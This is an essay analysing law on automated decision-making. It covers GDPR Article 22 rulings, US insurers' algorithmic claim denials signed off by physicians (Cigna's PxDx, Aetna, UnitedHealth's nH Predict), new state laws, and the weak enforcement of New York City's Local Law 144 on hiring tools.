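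Portugal's data protection authority also judged a process by its design, but reached the opposite result. A university planned to use exam-monitoring software that scored the likelihood of cheating, and argued that professors would decide whether to investigate. As Mike recounts, the authority rejected this argument in 2021 because the university had given professors no criteria for interpreting the scores, so they might routinely confirm them.

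It is probably too late to check the Austrian court's view against what advisers did. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all its AMAS data after the ban and has abandoned the project for good.

### Several small steps

The SCHUFA ruling deals with a single score that dominates what follows, but many processes have no such step. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines "multi-stage profiling", in which automated and human stages follow one another. According to Mike's summary of the paper, it is unclear where in such a process the decision lies, and whether to measure its significance by each separate outcome or by their combined effect. A court that looks only at the final stage may miss the automated steps that determined the result.

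In the hiring example, any of three steps could fairly be called the decision, and whether Article 22 applies, and to whom, depends on which one is chosen. If the decision is the recruiter's choice of five people, a human took it and Article 22 does not apply. If it is the screening, the employer took 900 automated decisions. If it is the score, even the 100 applicants whose files the recruiter read may have a claim, provided she drew strongly on the scores.

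The combined effects of many decisions are harder for the law to handle. A court may consider one rejection minor. But if forty employers use the same screening tool and it gives the same applicant a low score every time, she may be shut out of her occupation, even though no single employer excluded her from it.

Mike proposes that courts treat a sequence of automated steps as one decision when their combined effect on a person's livelihood, credit or access to services is significant. A deployer could then not escape Article 22 by dividing a process into small stages. He relies partly on the Italian data protection authority's case on the delivery company Deliveroo, which ranked its riders to determine who could book shifts at peak hours. No single shift mattered much, but the authority found that the system fell under Article 22 because it shaped what riders earned. The Amsterdam appeal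 court's 2023 reasoning about Uber's pricing, which affected drivers on every trip, also supports his proposal.

Mike overstates how consistent the national decisions are. For example, he cites AMAS in support, but his account of the case ends with the lower court's 2020 judgment and omits both later rulings.

### Could any input be the decision?

One objection to letting courts treat an earlier output as "the decision" is that almost every decision now involves some software, so deployers will not know which of their tools the law restricts. This is especially awkward for a credit agency, because the legal status of its score depends on how its customers use it. The same score could count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another.

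The European Data Protection Board wrote in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that it "cannot be excluded" that showing a user particular content through a recommender system is a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably where the consequences can be serious.

In 2026, an Austrian credit agency complained to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, that it was being held responsible because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision about a man. A mail-order company had looked up his credit score in April 2019, and he later asked the agency to explain its scoring. Mail-order companies use such scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal.

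In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), decided on 11 June, the court sided with the agency. The lower court had considered it sufficient that the score was generally a decisive factor for the agency's customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof required findings on whether a specific decision had affected this man and whether the score had decisively influenced it. The possibility of an effect alone did not entitle him to an explanation.

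That answers much of the objection. An output counts as a decision only if somebody acted on it, it largely determined what they did, and the person it concerned was significantly affected. The 2025 AMAS ruling shows that a deployer can win under this test. But the test also disadvantages applicants. The man may have no idea what the mail-order company did with his score in 2019, which is partly why he was asking for information. The Uber drivers had a similar problem because they needed inside information to prove that they were entitled to it.

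Mike suggests a different limit. He would exclude cases in which a system fails to connect someone with one opportunity, such as a single ride or delivery slot. He would include cases in which the system judges a person and lowers their standing in a way that is hard to reverse and controls their access to something substantial. This works well for delivery platforms, where a rider's low ranking carries over from shift to shift. It is harder to apply to the 900 rejected applicants because, although the tool judged them, their standing elsewhere has not changed if the employer deletes the scores afterwards. Mike regards automated filtering in recruitment as significant, and the GDPR's example of online recruitment suggests that he is right, but his test does not clearly lead to that result.

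The objection is weaker in hiring than in credit scoring. An employer that screens its own applicants knows whom it didn't hire, and may be able to tell from its records which files nobody opened. If the recruiter stopped reading at the hundredth file, the ranking determined the outcome for everyone below it.

### Recruitment as the 2027 enforcement priority

In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the subject of its sixth coordinated enforcement action, in which national data protection authorities examine the same issue in parallel. They will focus on automated tools for screening candidates, including those that use AI, and on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, along with the related right of access.

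The right of access matters because a rejected candidate usually cannot tell whether she was among the 900 or the 95. If employers have to disclose this, she will at least know whether there is a decision to contest.

The action will start in 2027, and the authorities have not yet published a questionnaire or a common method. If they ask employers only whether a recruiter reviews the tool's recommendations, the employer in the example could honestly answer yes. To find the 900, they would have to ask how many applications no one read. Participation is voluntary, so employers in some countries may not be asked either question.

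## Doctors who sign insurance denials

In the hiring example, no law specified who had to read the 900 unopened applications. In health insurance, many American states require a licensed physician to make the decision to deny payment for a treatment as medically unnecessary. The requirement applies whether or not the insurer uses software, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its process is not fully automated. But the insurer can still employ a doctor who signs whatever the software produces.

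### What the physician requirement covers

Insurers refuse some claims for administrative reasons, such as a lapsed policy or a missing code, and a clerk or a computer can handle these. A refusal on medical grounds contradicts the patient's own doctor, which is the usual argument for having another doctor make it.

According to ProPublica, which investigated the insurer Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, regulators expect an insurer's doctors, known as medical directors, to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use their own expertise. The statutes do not always spell this out. One provision of California's Health and Safety Code reserves medical denials for "a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" who is competent in the clinical issues involved, but that wording does not specify what the person must read first. A separate California regulation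 requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Maryland requires doctors who review claims under employers' group plans to be objective and flexible.

An insurer that reads the California provision literally may conclude that a doctor's signature is enough. Cigna has made a similar argument in court.

### How Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", uses a list that pairs tests and treatments with the illnesses for which Cigna accepts them. When a claim arrives, software compares the code for the test or treatment with the code for the diagnosis. If the pair is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If it is not, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it in a large batch to a medical director, who signs the batch electronically. The patient then receives a letter with the director's name on it.

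A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica of denying claims, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, the work would have taken about 10,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly thirty doctors full time for those two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

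Former executives said that having a nurse and a doctor review a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question, so Cigna had often paid these small claims. PxDx made it cheaper to deny them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without review. Staff estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged in their presentation that it would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. Cigna estimated in another document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

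These documents are better evidence of purpose than outsiders usually get, and they show that the aim was to save money. It is less clear whether Cigna also meant to get around the physician requirement. A former official who helped conceive the system said anonymously that he and his colleagues thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone" and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built it, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims. If he is right, the signature had no clinical function. But given its lawyers' approval, Cigna may have honestly believed that a signature was all the law required.

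Reading the file could have changed the result in at least one case. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which a $350 blood test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

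#### What Cigna replies

Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody loses care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which the company and the patients suing it each summarised their case. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial. It adds that they did not need long because the policies already reflected the medical literature.

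That defence is reasonable for some denials. If a policy covers a test for three illnesses and the claim is for a fourth, a doctor can confirm the mismatch quickly. But Cigna's list of what its directors consulted does not include the patient's medical records. By the company's own account, the doctors seem to have checked that the software applied the policy correctly, which is a much narrower task than judging whether the patient needed the test.

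### The lawsuit over PxDx

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*).

The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since the patients themselves alleged that doctors used the system to deny claims. Drozd wrote that even if Cigna deserved the benefit of the doubt in interpreting its own plans, it could not read them as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He applied the same reasoning to California's statute, adding that a doctor who spends an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot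 even oversee the algorithm.

This is one of the clearest judicial statements that a signature alone is not a professional decision. But Drozd was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and he has made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

Drozd made one factual finding in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer stated in an affidavit that PxDx denials generate a distinctive letter, and that the company had sent no such letter to three of the patients. The three offered no contrary evidence, so Drozd found that PxDx had not processed their claims. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Drozd also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, so the remaining claims concern how Cigna made its decisions and do not require proof that it should have paid.

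In its formal response to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, names two remaining plaintiffs. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath, jointly with a parallel case in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October 2026 to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied using PxDx, and that the last brief on that question be due in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027.

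### A doctor who did not read records, and no algorithm

The best-known sworn testimony about nominal review in insurance comes from a case in which nurses, not an algorithm, made the recommendations. A student with a rare immune disorder sued the insurer Aetna, and in a 2016 deposition Jay Ken Iinuma, its medical director for Southern California from 2012 to 2015, said that he had never looked at patients' records when deciding whether to approve or deny care. WTXL's *Former Aetna medical director admits to not reviewing patient records; investigation launched*, a syndicated CNN report, adds that he said he was following Aetna's training. Nurses read the records and made recommendations to him, and about once a month he might telephone a nurse for more details.

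Aetna called this "a gross misrepresentation of how the process actually works", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Aetna: Former medical director misrepresented our denial process*. In a statement carried by CBS News' *Aetna Medical Director*, a spokesperson said the company's medical directors are trained to review all available medical information. California's insurance commissioner opened an investigation in 2018 and said that denials without any physician reviewing the records would be "a significant concern", according to PropertyCasualty360's *California investigating Aetna* (2018).

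Iinuma's deposition is strong evidence of his own practice but weaker evidence of how Aetna's other doctors worked. If his account is accurate, his patients were still better off in one respect than those whose claims went through PxDx, because a nurse had read their records. Nominal review by physicians evidently predates current software, and a law that regulates only algorithms would not have covered what Iinuma described.

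### nH Predict and the predicted discharge date

PxDx handles inexpensive claims after treatment. A different dispute concerns elderly patients whose insurers stop paying while they are still in a nursing home recovering from a hospital stay.

These patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Many of these plans hire naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020, to manage this kind of care. Its software, nH Predict, uses data from similar patients to estimate how much a patient will recover, what help she will need and how many days she will stay.

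A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, then follows her progress and can approve more days but not deny them. Doubtful cases go to a physician called a medical director, and only medical directors can issue denials. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) reports about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

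#### What employees said

Most employee accounts of departing from the prediction concern the coordinators. The health news site STAT obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth told its case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the software projected. The company narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. According to an Ars Technica report republished by the AI Incident Database, staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

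For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. STAT's summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target, so a coordinator could perhaps offset one patient's long stay against another's short one. The target still gives staff a strong reason not to argue for extra days.

There is less evidence about the physicians. Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that they deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed longer. STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, also found a written example. A naviHealth medical director asserted that a patient named Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria, citing her predicted stay of 16.6 days. Two days later, naviHealth's client, a different insurer, refused to keep paying for her. The physician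 used the prediction as a reason but also asserted that Walter had recovered sufficiently, so it is unclear from the record whether the prediction decided the matter.

#### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict for coverage decisions, and said so to Healthcare Dive when patients sued in November 2023. In its 2026 memorandum, the company relies on written declarations from staff, who state that only medical directors issue denials and that these directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually, without relying on nH Predict. New medical directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training.

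The memorandum also concedes that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date on which they will review whether a patient still needs to be there, although UnitedHealth says that coordinators make the final choice of date using their clinical judgment. Coverage is most at risk on a review date, so a prediction that brings the date forward can affect when a patient loses coverage even if the physician never sees it. The physician's position resembles that of the recruiter in the hiring example, where the software determined which files reached her. UnitedHealth's description of the process does not include the override rate, or how often medical directors approve the doubtful cases they receive.

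#### The litigation against UnitedHealth and Humana

The patients in the Minnesota case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, say the insurer stopped paying after stays of 8 to 19 days, or in one instance refused to pay for any stay. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges that UnitedHealth disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from nH Predict, and that it systematically failed "to conduct any legitimate individual medical necessity determination". The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

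In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws on which they relied. He let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth states in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make its decisions, and the patients may try to prove that software made them. As in the Cigna case, the insurer's written promise became one of the main grounds for the patients' case.

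In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also produce performance, pay and disciplinary records since 2017 for its coordinators and medical directors. These records could show whether the 1% target affected individual patients and whether any physician had reason to fear disagreeing. The judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth used the software to make coverage decisions.

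In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) later gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. The compensation the patients want includes the amount they overpaid for their insurance. According to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides disputed in August whether UnitedHealth had raised a defence to the overpayment claim too late.

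A similar class action, filed in Kentucky in December 2023, alleges that Humana also used nH Predict to cut off nursing home care. Humana answered that it keeps a "human in the loop" whenever it uses AI and that only physician medical directors issue denials. Both insurers' answers about who makes the decision are compatible with the employees' accounts of how freely that person could make it.

### What Congress heard

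In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna, handled requests for care after a hospital stay. The patients in Minnesota rely on its figures for UnitedHealth, whose denial rate for this care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. NaviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019.

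The subcommittee obtained internal company documents, so its figures deserve more weight than a plaintiff's allegation. But the timing does not prove that nH Predict caused the rise. The report covers nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for the last two, and the magistrate judge accepted this on the evidence before her. The report's figures are also for refusals to authorise care in advance, whereas most of the Minnesota patients complain of stays cut short. UnitedHealth says that its medical directors never relied on the tool to refuse advance authorisation, and that coordinators have not used it at that stage since May 2023, which implies that coordinators did use it then during the years when denials rose. In public, UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised Medicare Advantage and its clinical practices.

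Members of Congress often cite appeal outcomes. In 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to Cigna about PxDx. ProPublica reported that she cited prior authorisation figures in which about 80% of denials were overturned on appeal, and suggested that PxDx might be leaving patients with bills their insurance should have covered. The patients suing UnitedHealth likewise allege that it reversed more than 80% of appealed denials. Such a high rate is evidence that many first reviews were poor. But it doesn't measure the share of all denials that were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an appeal often brings in new documents.

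Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, argued before the Senate Finance Committee in February 2024 that hospitals and insurers need to examine how their staff use an algorithm, as well as vetting the algorithm itself. This applies directly to nH Predict. A forecast of when a patient may go home is useful for arranging a wheelchair or a home nurse, but it becomes a limit on the patient's stay if managers judge staff by how closely they follow it. Mello testified as a scholar of how organisations govern AI, not as a witness to what happened inside naviHealth.

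She testified again in September 2025, before the House Energy and Commerce Committee's health subcommittee. Democratic members used that hearing to criticise WISeR, a federal pilot that has since begun in six states. Under WISeR, private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare and receive a share of the money the programme saves. A licensed clinician must make every decision to refuse, but that clinician works for a company that earns more when it refuses more requests.

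### Whether a one-second signature would satisfy the newer rules

#### The federal rule for Medicare Advantage

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule in April 2023 that has applied to Medicare Advantage plans since January 2024. It requires a plan to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before the plan refuses care on medical grounds, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision.

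CMS clarified in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end her care based on that prediction alone. The plan must first reassess her condition.

A one-second signature would not satisfy this rule unless somebody had already examined the patient's file. If a nurse had done so, as at Aetna, the insurer could argue that the physician "reviewed" the decision by approving the nurse's summary. The rule sets no minimum review time and does not require physicians to record what they read. CMS can audit and penalise plans, but patients have few ways to enforce the rule themselves, as the dismissal of most of the Minnesota claims illustrates. In late 2024 CMS proposed additional safeguards for AI in these plans but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

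#### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, amended the same section of the Health and Safety Code that Drozd was interpreting. It bars any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional may make that decision, and the law now requires the professional to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances.

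The older wording specified who had to decide but not what that person had to read, and the amendment adds this requirement. Nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so the batch signing ProPublica described would violate the text. Because the amendment also covers an "other software tool," it matters little whether PxDx counts as an algorithm.

SB 1120 lets regulators inspect the software, but to prove a violation they also need to know what the doctor opened and for how long. Insurers may already have that information. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared, and those spreadsheets made the 1.2-second calculation possible. A doctor who took a minute to skim a summary would be much harder to catch.

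#### Other states

Several states have followed with laws that differ in what they require of the doctor. The table covers laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026 and the Washington law from Khan's survey.

| Law | Rule for denials on medical grounds | Is a one-second signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | No |
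| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make the decision, "wholly or partly" | No, if the software in effect made the decision |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software must use the patient's own clinical information and may not itself deny care | Unclear, because the rule is about the software |
| Nebraska LB 77 | An algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial | Possibly, if the doctor's agreement counts as a further basis |
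| Washington | A physician must review an algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit | Depends on what counts as "review" |

Of these laws, only Arizona's would clearly have covered both Cigna's batches and Iinuma's reliance on nurses, because it regulates the doctor's reasoning regardless of where the recommendation came from. Nebraska's is the easiest to satisfy with a nominal reviewer, because the word "sole" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR.

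The Texas law looks strictest because it bans even partial automation of a denial. But it allows software to provide administrative support, and an insurer could say that a tool like PxDx merely sorts claims for a doctor to decide. A Texas court would then have to ask, as Drozd did, whether the doctor decided anything.

Most Americans with insurance through their job belong to plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance laws like these. Drozd held that California's physician requirement survives federal law because it regulates insurance, but that reasoning does not extend to self-funded plans. Federal rules require these plans to consult a health professional about a medical denial only when the patient appeals, and Cigna estimated that about one patient in twenty would appeal a PxDx denial. For the first decision, members depend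 on any terms about doctors in their plan documents, which the employer can usually amend.

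## Laws that let the deployer judge its own human involvement

In the Uber and AMAS cases, a court eventually examined what the reviewers contributed. Whether New York City's law on hiring tools and California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply also depends on how much a person contributes. But the deployer assesses this first, because the relevant facts are in its own process, and often nobody checks its assessment.

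### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the law was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

An employer may use a covered tool to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of each sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

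The law does not forbid a tool that does badly in its audit, nor does it require employers to offer a human alternative. It therefore imposes no duty that nominal review could satisfy. The recruiter's role matters only because it helps determine whether the law applies.

The law, as quoted by Inside Privacy, covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation which the employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, a score that a recruiter finds very useful substantially assists her. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law and had to write the detailed rules, defined the phrase more narrowly.

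### Three versions of the definition

The department published its first draft in September 2022. Under NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), an output would "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone and considers no other factors.
- The employer considers several criteria but gives the output more weight than any other.
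- The employer uses the output to "overrule or modify" conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

The words "or modify" could have made the law much broader. If a recruiter reads an applicant's file and ranks her second, then sees a low score and moves her down to sixth, the score has modified the recruiter's conclusion, whatever weight the employer says it carries. That reading would have brought the law close to the lower threshold Colorado later chose, under which a tool need only "materially influence" a decision.

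BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Workday, asked the department to delete those words. In its letter, included in the New York City department's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, BSA argued that the statute set "a relatively high threshold" and should not cover outputs that merely contribute to a decision.

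The department dropped "or modify" from the definition in its second draft that December, also titled *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). It said only that it had changed the definition in response to comments, "to ensure it is focused". BSA had wanted this deletion, but its letter may not have been the reason for it.

The final version, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), kept the December wording on human judgment but extended the law to more software. Both drafts had covered only software that its makers refined through cross-validation, a way of checking a model's accuracy, or by using training and testing data. HireVue, which sells video interviewing and assessment software, warned that a vendor could avoid the law by skipping cross-validation. The department removed that condition,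 but an employer can still avoid the law by changing how it describes its use of the software.

### How weighing other factors takes an employer outside the law

In the earlier example of an employer with 1,000 applications and five jobs, the law applies if the tool rejects 900 applicants before anyone reads their files, because the score is the only factor in those rejections. The final rule gives a similar example, in which an employer needs an audit for a résumé-screening tool even though the tool does not make the final hiring decision. The city's rule is clearer on this point than Article 22 of the GDPR.

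Now suppose the recruiter opens every file and sees the score next to it. The employer says that she gives equal weight to the score, the applicant's experience and the cover letter. By that account, she neither relies on the score alone nor gives it more weight than any other criterion. If the employer adds that she never lets the score overrule her own conclusions, the tool falls outside all three parts of the definition, and the employer needs no audit and owes applicants no notice.

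The score may still largely determine who gets an interview, even though it officially counts for only a third. If nearly all the applicants have similar experience and letters, they differ mainly in their scores.

*Null Compliance* found employers that told applicants they did not rely *solely* on automated tools. The law still covers such an employer if the score carries more weight than any other factor. To fall outside the law, the employer must be able to say that at least one other factor counts for as much.

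The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a civil rights group that works on technology, objected in written comments that the definition was narrower than the statute and warned of "a loophole companies could exploit". An employer could give several automated tools equal weight so that none of them would meet the definition. Read literally, the rule might then exempt a process in which two programs made the whole decision. The group added that a tool with 40% of the weight might escape because another factor had slightly more, while a tool with 15% might be covered because many other factors each had less.

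The group suggested covering any tool whose output is "an important or significant factor" in the decision. That would have been closer to the statute's wording, but employers would still have had to judge for themselves what was significant.

A weight test has some merit. Joseph Abraham of Talogy, an assessment company, asked the department about a score based 90% on interviewers' ratings and 10% on a machine-learning tool. The final rule probably exempts that tool, which seems reasonable if it has so little effect. But the weights may exist only in a policy document or in the recruiter's head, and the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the rules did not require employers to disclose them. Even the recruiter may not know the true weights, especially if she sees the score before she reads the file.

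### What witnesses told the city

Most speakers at the hearing on 23 January 2023 opposed the revised definition, according to JD Supra. One of them was Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law. She said that human decision-making "always has some role to play" in hiring, and that a strict reading "may provide employers a loophole" (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *DCWP Rules Hearing*, 2023).

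Shea Brown, chief executive of the auditing company BABL AI, called the bar "excessively high". In his experience, employers very rarely relied on a tool alone or let it overrule people. He worried that employers and vendors would claim exemption because a tool's outputs were "just one of many factors". Rafael Espinal of the Freelancers Union said the limited scope would make the law "practically useless".

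In a statement read by a colleague, Frida Polli, founder of the hiring software company Pymetrics, said the draft would exempt "many, if not most, hiring technologies". She also questioned the exemption's assumption that adding a human reviewer makes results fairer, since reviewers have biases of their own.

The second part of the draft's definition covers a tool that carries more weight than any other criterion, even if a person makes the final choice. Three critics overlooked this. Andrew Hamilton, a former chapter president of the National Black MBA Association, said the draft required audits only where an employer had "completely handed over control of the hiring to computers", and Brooks-Powers and Polli described it in similar terms.

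The research institute Data & Society was more accurate in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). It wrote that the rules appeared to cover only tools that replace human judgment "either entirely or predominantly", whereas employers typically do not use such tools for final decisions. It predicted that the definition would exclude most of the tools on the market. In *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools*, Schwarz told the department for the New York Civil Liberties Union that the law "falls far short" of comprehensive protection and urged it to strengthen the rules.

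Only Ryan Carrier of the non-profit ForHumanity alleged that anyone was already planning to evade the law. He said he had "already heard of providers" who meant to get around it by changing how they described their systems. His claim is hearsay, without names or details. Merve Hickok, a researcher and former human resources manager, accused some employers and interest groups of trying to "create loopholes" by lobbying over the definitions. Lobbying for a narrower rule is legal and does not show that those employers would later misdescribe their hiring.

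Several witnesses had commercial interests in the definition. BABL AI sells audits, so a broader law would bring it more customers. Pymetrics wanted older kinds of hiring tests to face the same audits as newer software. Criteria Corp, which sells tests that do not use machine learning, asked the city to confirm that such tests were exempt.

Employers and their suppliers mostly welcomed the clarification and asked for practical changes. Jason Albert of ADP, which provides payroll and recruitment services, said the revised rules gave companies "greater certainty". He asked the department to delay enforcement and to let a company's own staff conduct audits if they had not helped develop the tool. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, also wanted a delay and mostly asked how to calculate the audit results. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned against "overly broad requirements"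 that would make employers unsure whether they could use hiring technology.

### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students looked for the documents it requires. *Null Compliance* reports on their search, which covered a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mainly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes, roughly what a determined applicant might do. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct any mistakes.

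They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no notice online might not use such a tool, or might send its notices by email, which the law allows. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would not have seen those emails. Another employer might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its recruiters gave the score too little weight for the law to apply. Others might never have heard of the law, or might have paid for an audit and kept the results private.

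An outsider who finds no notice cannot tell whether the law required the employer to post one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". They could therefore count the employers that complied, but could not calculate what share of the employers covered by the law had done so.

The employers' replies to the researchers' emails give some idea of how they used this discretion. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may not have used a covered tool. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but kept them out of its New York hiring to comply, so the law did change some behaviour. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

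The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. They report an impact ratio for each group, which is usually the group's selection rate divided by that of the most frequently selected group. In American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Lawyers may consider withholding an audit safer, because a bad ratio could help an applicant sue, while the city's penalties are comparatively small.

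Most employers in the sample offered professional jobs, and the students searched soon after the law took effect. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) still attributes the law's limited effectiveness to employers' freedom to decide whether it applies to them. It adds that the city's official example audit combines results from different employers and positions. A tool that disadvantages a group in one type of job could therefore look fair overall.

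### Who checks the employer's answer

In June 2025 the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a council committee that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" and said the department had not received many complaints. Her remarks about expertise and resources are credible because they do not flatter her agency.

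The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

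The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. They found at least 17 potential violations where the department had found one problem, including some about the quality of the audits and the independence of those who carried them out. These findings concern the department's work and do not establish that any particular company broke the law.

Timko and Schmidt note that researchers had listed these 32 companies because the companies had published bias audits. Most had therefore presumably accepted that the law applied to them, so the comparison reveals little about employers that had decided it did not. The auditors did search federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other employers and vendors that the law might cover, and criticised the department for not following up such leads.

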